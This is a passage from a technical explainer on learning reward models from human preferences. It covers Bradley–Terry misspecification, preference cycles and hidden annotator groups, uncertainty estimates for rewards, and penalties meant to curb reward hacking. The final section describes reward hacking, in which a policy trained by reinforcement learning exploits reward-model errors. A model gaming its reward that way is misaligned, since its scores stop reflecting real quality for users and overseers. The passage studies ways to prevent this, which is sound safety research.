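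Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever Bradley–Terry can represent a dataset's preferences, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preferences. The original dataset's winners and losers may still be dependent. For example, when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and choose between two samples from one language model, a better loser makes a better winner more likely, even though Bradley–Terry is correct. Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry may be misspecified when developers create the chosen response by editing the rejected one. That is a good reason to check the fit, but dependence alone does not prove the model wrong.

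### Changing the pairs changes the reward

When no scores fit exactly, pairs with more labels count more, as in the earlier example with 1,000 comparisons of A and C. In a cycle, this can decide which draft comes first. The table shows the fitted order when one pair has ten times as many labels as each other pair and all the majorities stay at 70%.

| Pair with extra labels | Fitted order |
|---|---|
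| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
| C and A | C, B, A |

The top draft leads the bottom one by 0.71 each time. With β = 0.25 and equal starting probabilities, reinforcement learning would make the top draft about 17 times as probable as the bottom one. The developer could therefore produce three very different language models from the same opinions. The weighting also applies across prompts, since a network that can't fit every prompt will fit the common ones best.

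*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) divides each vote's weight by its pair's share of all votes, so that every pair counts equally. This would restore the three equal scores in the cycle. But weighting pairs equally is still a choice, and it amplifies the noise in pairs with few votes and doesn't help with pairs that have none.

Collecting more labels does not remove the error caused by a model that doesn't fit the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues simulated two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the model was correct, and from 10.2 to 6.6 when it was not. The estimated scores approached the best-fitting scores about equally well in both cases, so stable scores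 are not evidence that the model fits.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is correct, it learns faster from some datasets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two factors, and one is the margin, which is the true score gap between two responses. The model ranks a pair correctly if the error in its estimated gap is smaller than the margin.

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs constrain the scores of the responses that the developer cares about. For two score functions f and g that the network could learn, let Δf and Δg be the gaps they give to a pair. The connectivity is the smallest possible value of

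E[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var(f − g)

The numerator averages over the compared pairs. The denominator is the variance of f − g across test responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If the ratio is close to zero, two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still disagree about the test responses, so the labels give little basis for choosing between the functions. This would happen if people compared emails that differed in politeness but the test emails differed in length.

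Their bound combines the two factors. For any k above zero,

accuracy ≥ P(margin ≥ k) − D · complexity / (k² · connectivity)

where D is a constant, and the complexity term is larger for more flexible networks and shrinks as labels accumulate. In simulations with 16 items, spacing the true scores more evenly improved accuracy, especially with few labels. Drawing losers that were much too easy or much too hard reduced both connectivity and accuracy. Choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large.

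The researchers then trained a separate linear score on 10,000 comparisons from each of four real datasets, using embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four scores on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
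| SHP (online forums) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave higher accuracy than the two datasets that had larger margins but lower connectivity, which fits the theory. However, PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of the connectivity of Anthropic's data and slightly higher accuracy. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its prompts matched the test prompts, and the test labels came from another reward model. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

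### Hidden groups and the Borda count

A dataset without cycles can still produce a misleading score if it mixes labels from people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their instructions, or the day of the week.

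They imagine a chatbot that gives college admissions advice to high school students, most of them from high-income families. To add numbers to their example, suppose essay advice is worth 1 point to every student, while information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, is worth 10 points to the 20% who have low incomes and nothing to the rest. The grant information has the higher average value, 2 points against 1. But 80% of students prefer the essay advice, so its fitted reward is higher by ln 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.5 and equal starting probabilities, the trained chatbot would give the essay advice 94% of the time.

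Suppose 60% of people belong to one group and 40% to another, and everyone always chooses the response they value more. In this example, the majority's choice differs from the response with the higher average value. With three responses, the fit can contradict both.

| Draft | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 1.24 |
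| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |

Draft A has by far the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the other drafts. The fit nevertheless ranks B first and predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A. If the developer had left out C, which everyone likes less than B, the fit would have ranked A first.

The Borda count, a response's average probability of beating the others, explains this. B has the highest Borda count because it always beats C. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry fit orders responses by Borda count if people compare every pair equally often, the data are unlimited and the scores are unrestricted. Under these conditions, a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model gets the Borda ranking even if they didn't choose to rank that way.

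The Borda count also equals a response's average percentile in people's personal rankings, so it doesn't reflect how strongly a person prefers their favourite to the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is harmful in the grant example but could be a safeguard elsewhere, because giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Annotators may also gain by lying. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and their favourite, A, would come first.

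The fit does rank responses by average value if individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same, reasonably behaved distribution for each one. People disagree much more about the grant information than about the essay advice, so this condition fails. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value, even from unlimited comparisons. Like Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, this result reflects a limit of the labels, not of Bradley–Terry in particular.

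What an algorithm can do is flag responses on which people seem to disagree. In distributional preference learning, the network outputs a distribution of values for each response. One version uses a mean μ and a standard deviation s, so that

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

The spread represents disagreement, so it need not shrink as labels accumulate. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed values.

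Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's data, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They measured the share of the variation in value that the responses explained. For the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without being given the instructions behind each label.

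They also gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The distributional model with fixed values did so in 32.1% of pairs when they scored each response by the mean of its distribution, but in only 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile. With the 1st percentile, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The benefit therefore came from the cautious scoring rule, which the experiment did not use to train a chatbot.

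### Predicting a pair without a score

The mean-and-variance version can't represent a cycle, because the response with the higher mean always wins the majority. To represent one, a developer can train a network to predict the preference for a pair directly. A general preference model gives each response several numbers. In the simplest case there are two, u and w, and the quantity inside the logistic function is

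u(A) · w(B) − w(A) · u(B)

Swapping A and B changes the sign of the comparison score, so the two win probabilities add up to one. If drafts A, B and C have the coordinates (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

A model that gives each draft two numbers can't represent every pattern of preferences. The coordinates of A, B and C add up to zero, so a fourth draft's advantages over them do too, and it can't beat all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested a case of this kind, using UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty to construct data in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The two-number model failed to learn the cycle, but a model designed to separate a common ranking from cyclic preferences learned it. Because the researchers constructed the cycles,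 the test doesn't show how often people produce them.

Without a score, a developer can't apply a quality threshold to a single response. Picking the best of 16 candidates takes up to 120 pairwise predictions instead of 16 scores, and a cycle may leave no best candidate. Reinforcement learning also needs a new objective, because a response's win probability depends on the response it is compared with.

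One such objective is Nash learning from human feedback, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as choosing the policy with the highest worst-case win probability against any other policy. For the 70% cycle, that policy gives each draft a third of the time and wins half of all comparisons against any opponent. If one response beats every other by a majority, the policy always gives that response.

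The policy with the best worst-case win probability, called the Nash policy, can differ from the one with the best average. Suppose 90% of people prefer draft A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. A has the highest average win probability, 65%, but the Nash policy chooses C two-thirds of the time and A only a sixth, because C is the only draft that most people prefer to A.

Dropping the score doesn't recover the strength of people's preferences either. In the college example, the Nash policy would give only the essay advice, however much the other 20% valued the grant information.

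### How often human labels form cycles

Typical reward datasets can't show how common cycles are, because they have two responses per prompt and a cycle needs at least three. In theory, cycles could be frequent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers every possible mix of the six rankings of three responses and finds that about 6% of the mixes produce a majority cycle. Under its assumptions about random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A cycle among poor responses may not matter, though, if another response beats each of them by majority vote.

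In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) asked professional designers to compare every pair of four AI-generated designs for each prompt. Five designers judged each set on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour. The majority preferences formed a cycle on 6.2–15.0% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21.1% expected from random rankings.

The researchers computed the same rate for three older datasets by drawing five people and four items at a time. It was 10.7% for sushi rankings, 14.6% for film ratings and 6.0% for judgements of the quality of AI-generated images.

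Many of these cycles may be due to sampling error. In the design data, 47% of pairs split 3–2, so one different vote would have reversed the majority for any of those pairs. No individual designer's judgements in the released data formed a cycle, but the designers kept comparing until their rankings were settled, which may have removed inconsistencies.

Low cycle rates do not rule out factions with opposing tastes. If there are two factions and each is consistent, the larger one wins every comparison and no cycle appears, as in the A, B and C table above. The low cycle rates that Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues found are therefore not enough to support their conclusion that there are no such factions and that a single weak shared order explains the data.

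In the largest recent test on text, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley–Terry with more flexible models, including one that allows cycles, on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes between language models. The flexible models reduced the prediction loss by at most 0.0002 nats per vote and did worse than Bradley–Terry on unseen pairs of language models. If every vote had come from a cycle in which each language model beat the next 70% of the time, allowing cycles could have reduced the loss by 0.082 nats per vote. Cycles therefore seem to matter little for these average win rates, although cycles on individual prompts could cancel out in the average.

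The votes did violate Bradley–Terry in another way, because results between related models were more lopsided than their scores predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across the dataset, relative to unrelated models, the log-odds between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as the score gap predicted. For different sizes from one generation, the factor was 1.26.

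Bakshi and colleagues suggest that similar models share many strengths and weaknesses, so comparisons between them are less noisy. If the random parts of two models' values have correlation ρ, their difference has a standard deviation proportional to √(1 − ρ). If unrelated models have no correlation, a factor of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Hidden groups of voters who care about features that related models share could produce the same pattern, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

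Two samples from one language model are even more alike, so reward models might have this problem too. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a factor of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but did not find this effect when they analysed the training portion alone.

When language models supply the labels, the amount of inconsistency depends on how the developer asks for them. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 2.0% for one set of GPT-4o labels. It also finds that letting models reason step by step before ranking a pair made their judgements more accurate but less transitive. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* tested and rejected the hypothesis that such inconsistencies are noise around a single ranking, for nearly every model and dataset.

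Developers may remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or gives less weight to labels that conflict with a reward model already aligned with human judgements. This makes sense if the conflicts are mistakes, but if they reflect real differences between people, it removes the evidence that a single score cannot represent everyone's preferences.

### How a false model can still rank well

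Bradley–Terry can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. Xiao and colleagues show that when each pair has a single label, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest fitted score, even if the labels on the other responses contain cycles. When a pair has several labels, they propose replacing them with the majority's choice. The fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is the Copeland rule.

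The guarantee for single labels applies to the recorded winner, which may not be the population's favourite. In the two-group example, 60% of people prefer A to each of the other drafts. If a different person labels each pair, A wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, B wins both of its 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time.

With many labels per pair, replacing them with the majority label would reliably rank A first. It would also make a 60% preference look unanimous, so the score gap would depend on regularization or early stopping. For the college chatbot, majority labels would favour essay advice more strongly, because they would discard the 20% of labels that favour grant information.

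The Arena results are more direct evidence that a false statistical model can produce a good ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores for the relationships between models, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.9999. No two related models swapped places, and the largest change was 8 points on the Elo scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, which limited the correction's effect.

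The odds between related models changed more. On new votes, plain Bradley–Terry scores put their log-odds about 9% too close to zero. A company using the scores to decide whether a new version is better than the old one would usually decide correctly, but it would underestimate the improvement. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would be enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points, without relying on the scores.

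## Putting intervals around a learned reward

A few hundred direct votes are enough to compare two versions of a language model, but annotators cannot judge every response the models write. For a response no one has judged, the margin of error has to come from the reward model. The standard-error formula for linear scores gives this margin when the features are fixed. In a large network the features change during training, so developers rely on approximations.

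*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of these methods from ETH Zurich, separates the two kinds of uncertainty with a standard formula. Let Y be 1 if an annotator prefers draft A to draft B and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a 1 under one plausible set of network weights. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

where the variance and average on the right run over all plausible sets of weights. Var(p) is epistemic and the other term is aleatoric. If every plausible reward model gives A a 50% chance, the terms are 0 and 0.25, and more labels won't help. If half of the models give 10% and half give 90%, the average is still 50%, but the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. More labels would then show which half is right.

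### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of K reward models that a developer trains on the same paired labels from different random starting weights, sometimes with a different random resample of the labels for each. If the models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, the developer reports their average r̄ and their standard deviation

u = √[Σ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1)]

The interval is r̄ ± m · u, where the multiplier m sets the width. The models tend to agree where the labels determine the score and to differ where they don't, so u measures epistemic uncertainty. It does not measure disagreement among annotators, because if people split evenly between two responses and there are plenty of labels, every model will learn a gap near zero.

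The interval r̄ ± 2u is not guaranteed to contain the true reward 95% of the time, because the random starts may cover only some of the reward functions consistent with the labels.

Training K full models multiplies the compute for both training and scoring by K. A version that takes less compute keeps one frozen language model and trains K small networks, called heads, on its embedding of each response. The language model then runs only once per response. But if its embeddings of a careful medical answer and a subtly dangerous one are nearly identical, every head will give them similar scores and u will stay small.

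A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, or 0.8% of the original 16.8 million. Training K adapters therefore takes far less memory than training K models, and the adapters can change the embedding, but each response still has to go through the whole network once per adapter.

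Monte Carlo dropout makes an ensemble from a single model. The developer trains a language model with DPO while randomly switching off part of the input to its last layer, then scores each response K times, redrawing at random which part is switched off each time.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation needs only one fit. The usual version starts from the regularized logistic fit of a linear score θᵀφ, where φ is a frozen language model's embedding and the penalty acts as a normal prior with variance 1/λ on each weight. It then replaces the exact distribution of the weights given the labels with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature there:

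H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) vᵢvᵢᵀ + λI

u = √(φᵀH⁻¹φ)

Here vᵢ is the difference between the two responses' features in comparison i, and I is the identity matrix. H is the Fisher information from the section on logistic models, with λ added to each diagonal entry, and u again measures epistemic uncertainty.

In the example from that section, 100 comparisons differed in politeness and four in length. With λ = 1, the standard deviations of the two weights are about 0.24 and 0.71. If none of the comparisons differed in formality, the standard deviation of its weight is exactly 1, the same as before labelling. With no data on formality, the width of that weight's interval depends on the developer's assumption about λ. With λ = 0.01, the standard deviation for formality would be 10, while the one for politeness would hardly change.

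*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because the developer would otherwise have to recompute the whole sum whenever new labels changed the weights. The factor is at most 0.25, so dropping it counts each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. This would reduce the standard deviation for politeness from 0.24 to 0.10.

### Networks that output a distribution

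A third approach trains one network to output a whole distribution of rewards for each response. The mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues was an example, with a normal link. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a logistic link instead. Their network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A beats B) = ∫ σ(z) · N(z; μ_A − μ_B, s_A² + s_B²) dz

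where N(z; a, b) is the normal density with mean a and variance b. A wider spread pulls the probability towards 50%. A gap of 2 between the means gives 88% with no spread, but only 77% if the difference has a standard deviation of 2. A gap of 1.23 with no spread also gives 77%, so labels on one pair cannot separate a wide spread from a small gap. That takes comparisons with other responses.

A smaller spread raises the likelihood when the network ranks a pair correctly, and a larger spread raises it when the ranking is wrong. For example, if the chosen response's mean is 2 points below the rejected one's, raising the standard deviation of the difference from 0 to 2 lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.49. The spread should therefore grow where labels contradict the means, so it mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

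However, the code printed in the paper averages log σ(z) over 1,000 random draws, while the formula takes the logarithm of the average of σ(z). This raises the loss in the example from 2.13 to 2.36. Because −log σ is convex, reducing the spread lowers the printed version's loss for every pair, whether the ranking is right or wrong. If the experiments used this code, the spreads can't have the meaning they have in the derivation.

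Sun and colleagues do not use s directly as their measure of uncertainty. They compute how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with that of another response,

overlap = √[2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)] · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / [4(s₁² + s₂²)])

and average this over many other responses. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the average overlap rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as it should. For ordinary chat it was 0.031. For mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese it was between 0.046 and 0.065, which they take as a sign that the method also detects epistemic uncertainty. But overlap also increases when the means move closer together, so both results could arise without any change in the spreads.

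*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with ratings from 1 to 9. Its reward model is a language model with a prompt that requests a rating. The probabilities that it gives to the nine digits as its next word, rescaled to add up to one, form the distribution. Then

P(A beats B) = Σₛ p_A(s) · P(B's rating is below s)

These distributions can take any shape. For a joke that half the annotators love and half hate, the model could put half the probability on a rating of 2 and half on 8, which a normal distribution can't do. If the ratings are instead continuous and follow Gumbel distributions of a fixed shape, the same approach gives the Bradley–Terry model.

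Ties count as a loss for both responses, so if two responses are each equally likely to get any of the nine ratings, each beats the other only 44% of the time. The paired labels also leave the scale undetermined. If no response ever gets an 8, changing every 9 to an 8 would leave all the predicted preferences the same but lower the average rating, which the method uses as the reward. To address this, the method uses extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad, which steer the ratings towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively.

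On a 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the rating-based loss with the Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Calibration error, the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 26.7% for the starting Qwen2.5 model to 10.6% after training on preferences and 5.2% with the quality labels. These figures concern the three quality levels rather than preferences between responses, and the comparison does not include a Bradley–Terry model. They show that training improved the calibration of the ratings, but not that rating distributions are better calibrated than logistic scores.

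| Method | What the developer trains | Work to score one response | Uncertainty measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K whole models | K full passes | Epistemic |
| Head ensemble | K small heads | One full pass, K small ones | Epistemic, given the embedding |
| Adapter ensemble | K low-rank adapters | K full passes | Epistemic |
| Dropout with DPO | One language model | One pass each through the new and original models, K last layers | Epistemic, last layer only |
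| Laplace, linear head | One layer of weights | One full pass, one matrix product | Epistemic, given the embedding |
| Mean and variance | One model, two outputs | One full pass | Mainly aleatoric |
| Rating distribution | One model, nine probabilities | One full pass | Mainly aleatoric |

### From reward bounds to probability bounds

An interval in reward points is hard to interpret, so *RewardUQ* converts it to probabilities:

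upper bound = σ(upper reward of A − lower reward of B)

lower bound = σ(lower reward of A − upper reward of B)

This treats the errors in the two scores as if they could take their worst values in opposite directions at the same time. In practice they often move together. Here are the scores that an ensemble of five models might give to two drafts:

| Model | Draft A | Draft B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
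| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

All five models prefer A by about one point. But with m = 2, A's interval runs from 0.57 to 1.83 and B's from −0.25 to 0.65, so they overlap, and the formula cannot rule out that B is better. The variance of a gap is

u_A² + u_B² − 2ρ · u_A · u_B

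where ρ is the correlation between the two scores across the models. Here ρ is 0.99, and the formula for the bounds amounts to setting it to −1.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Bounds on P(A beats B) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (worst case) | 0.54 | 48% to 89% |
| 0 (independent errors) | 0.39 | 56% to 86% |
| 0.99 (actual) | 0.10 | 69% to 77% |

High correlations are likely, because each model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without affecting the fit. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₀))² when training ensembles, which keeps the scores centred on zero. Taking the standard deviation of the gaps is simpler and removes the constant. The worst-case rule never gives a narrower interval than the one for the gap, but it can hide a preference on which the whole ensemble agrees.

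### Four methods on one benchmark

*RewardUQ* compares head ensembles, adapter ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate using UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They also trained each method on a Skywork dataset of 77,000 comparisons and a Tulu 3 dataset of 273,000. They tested all the trained models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs for chat, safety and reasoning.

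The researchers started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Adapter ensembles and dropout need more computing power, so the researchers tested them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

They count a prediction as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Each test pair then falls into one of four groups: confident and right, confident and wrong, unconfident and right, or unconfident and wrong. To compare methods, they combine the confident groups into a ranking score. If w is the share of pairs ranked correctly, C_T the share that are confident and right, and C_F the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

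C_T / [w + 0.2(1 − w)] − C_F / [(1 − w) + 0.2w]

It rewards accuracy and confidence together and can favour reward models that a cautious developer would avoid. The reward models in the examples below all rank 80% of pairs correctly.

| Intervals | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 40% | 4% | 0.37 |
| Narrower | 60% | 10% | 0.44 |
| Zero width | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |

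Of the confident predictions, 9% are wrong with wide intervals and 20% with zero-width intervals, yet the zero-width intervals get the higher ranking score. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that its score involves trade-offs that may not suit every use.

The researchers measure the calibration of the bounds separately. They sort the pairs into bins by upper bound and check whether the observed share of wins in each bin exceeds the average bound. If the bounds in a bin average 70% and A wins 75% of the time, the bin adds five points times its share of the pairs to the total. A bound above the observed share adds nothing, so a useless interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score.

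The Laplace approximation had the highest ranking score in most settings but scored below the head ensemble when trained on UltraFeedback. The model's size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. The Laplace approximation and head ensembles, which leave the language model frozen, did much better with the Skywork models. With the generic Qwen 3 models, they did worse than adapter ensembles and dropout, which can adapt the network. Most earlier studies started from generic models, and *RewardUQ* concludes that many of them could have done better with a different starting point.

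Larger models ranked more pairs correctly, but the gains in the ranking score shrank, which the researchers attribute to greater overconfidence in large models. The confident-and-wrong rates, shown only in charts, fall more slowly with size than the confident-and-right rates rise. Calibration was similar across methods, with errors typically below 0.10 for the predicted probabilities and below 0.04 for the bounds. However, the error of the bounds rose sharply for head ensembles on the generic 32-billion-parameter model.

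The advantage of the Skywork models is plausible, but its size is uncertain. They had already been trained on about 400 times as many preference pairs as UltraFeedback contains, and every test used RewardBench. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves that benchmark out of one of its averages because of known contamination, meaning that test material has ended up in training data. If the Skywork models' 26 million pairs included test material, the models would look more accurate than they are, and their confidence would look better justified than it is. The intervals also treat the starting model's embedding as known, so they leave out any uncertainty from that earlier training.

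### Annotators who differ in reliability

The methods so far assume that every label is equally informative. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let reliability depend on the annotator's characteristics w, such as age or familiarity with language models:

P(A beats B) = σ(g(w) · [r(x, A) − r(x, B)])

The careful and hurried annotators described earlier had positive reliability, but here reliability g can also be zero or negative. If A is one point better than B, an annotator with g = 2 chooses A 88% of the time, one with g = 0 chooses at random, and one with g = −1 chooses A 27% of the time.

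The reward is linear in the features of a frozen language model, and the annotator's reliability, g, is linear in the annotator's characteristics. One coefficient in g is fixed because otherwise doubling every reliability and halving every reward would give the same probabilities, as would changing the sign of both.

The likelihood can have several peaks when both sets of weights are free, but only one if either set is fixed. Liu and colleagues therefore alternate, taking a small step on the reward weights and then a small step on the reliability weights. They prove that the estimates converge on the true values, with a squared error of order 1/n for n labels, under these conditions:

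- The model is correct, and all features and weights are bounded.
- The responses and annotators vary enough to identify every weight.
- The reward weights and reliability weights are only weakly linked in the likelihood.
- The procedure starts close enough to the truth.

The 95% interval for a reward is

θ̂ᵀφ ± 1.96 · √(φᵀS²φ/n)

S² = [I_rr − I_rg · I_gg⁻¹ · I_gr]⁻¹

Here I_rr is the information per label about the reward weights, I_gg is the information per label about reliability, and I_rg and I_gr measure the overlap between them. The subtraction accounts for having to estimate reliability as well. With one reward weight and one reliability weight, information of 1 for each and an overlap of 0.6, the standard error of the reward weight is 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 times what it would be if reliability were known.

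In simulations with three reward weights and two reliability weights, intervals for the reward at four test points contained the true value in 92–94% of runs with 200 labels, about 92% with 400 and 95% with 600. The intervals are therefore slightly too narrow in small samples, even when the model is correct.

The application to real data is much more demanding than the simulations because it has fewer comparisons per reward weight. The researchers built 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and used 80% of them to train a reward with 2,048 weights. That is about 17 comparisons per weight, compared with 67 in the smallest simulation. The theory assumes that the number of weights stays fixed while the number of labels grows without limit, so I would not assume that 95% intervals from PRISM have 95% coverage.

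The reported intervals for reliability are extremely narrow. People aged 55–64 have a coefficient of 0.283 relative to the baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. But the formula for these intervals treats all comparisons as independent, even though each person supplied 28 on average. A few unusual people in an age group could shift its coefficient by far more than the interval's half-width of 0.006.

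A low reliability estimate may also just reflect a difference in taste. In the college advice example, low-income students prefer information about grants and most others prefer essay advice. A model with one shared reward could fit these votes by assigning low-income students negative reliability. It would then count each of their votes for grant information as evidence for essay advice, and the interval around the reward would narrow as more of them voted.

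Liu and colleagues also use their intervals to compare the responses of two language models, Zephyr and Dolly, on 805 prompts. They call a winner only if the interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval runs from −1.14 to 1.18, so they tie. Two cocktail recipes scored 1.45 and −0.10, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71, so the first wins. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4% with ties counted as half a win, which means it had only six more wins than losses.

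These intervals use the sum of the two scores' variances, on the grounds that answers from different language models are independent. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated even when different models wrote the answers. The formula for linear scores avoids this problem because it applies the covariance matrix to the difference in features. If two answers have similar features, adding the variances makes the interval too wide and produces too many ties.

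### Penalizing uncertain rewards

Once a reward model reports its uncertainty, a developer can subtract it from the reward:

adjusted reward = r̄ − k · u

Researchers hope that reinforcement learning will then avoid reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce responses that score highly only because the reward model is unreliable on them. Other versions use the lowest score in the ensemble or discard uncertain samples.

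Two papers from 2024 give their conclusions about ensembles in their titles: *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues) and *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues).

Training an ensemble from different starting weights can't reveal errors that come from the labels or from the language model that all the members share. Suppose annotators tended to prefer longer answers, and all five models in an ensemble overrate a long, empty answer by about 2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between them. With k = 2, the penalty is 0.6, so the answer is still overrated by about 1.4. Adding more models doesn't help, because it makes the average more stable without changing their shared error.

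In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) explicitly states the necessary assumption that a reward's average error is limited by an increasing function of its uncertainty. The method gives less weight to rewards when an ensemble of value estimates disagrees or when annotators' ratings vary. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with artificial annotators who gave numerical ratings, so the results are weak evidence about language models trained on yes/no labels.

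Sun and colleagues tested a penalty by training Qwen2.5-3B with PPO. They split four preference datasets in half, trained a reward model on one half, and used a second reward model, trained on the other half, as a stand-in for true quality. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, measured quality began to collapse after about 1,500 steps. An ensemble of five models delayed the collapse slightly. With their penalty of 10 times the average overlap, the collapse came at about 3,000 steps and the peak was higher. When a user asked how to get free clothes, the final Bradley–Terry policy scolded them, while the policy trained with the penalty suggested second-hand shops and online groups.

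Most of the improvement came from the penalty. With a penalty weight of zero, the new reward model was only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, and with a weight of 100 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. It is less clear what the penalty responds to. The method compares each response with the last 10,000 samples, and any response with an unusual score overlaps little with them and so gets a small penalty. If every spread is 1, a response with the same mean as the others gets a penalty of 10, and one with a mean 6 points higher gets a penalty of 0.1. A new exploit with an extreme score would therefore get little penalty at first, and the penalty would grow only as similar scores filled the last 10,000 samples. The penalty may work partly by discouraging the policy from producing many responses with similar scores.

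On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the new model ranked 50.2% of pairs correctly, about the same as chance, with an average loss of 1.02. Predicting 50% for every pair would have given a loss of 0.69, so the model's predictions were far too confident. The ordinary ensemble had almost the same results.

Liu and colleagues penalised uncertainty when choosing the best of N responses by picking the one with the highest lower confidence limit on its reward, as Zhu and colleagues had proposed for linear rewards. They used a language model to generate 128 responses to each of 805 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

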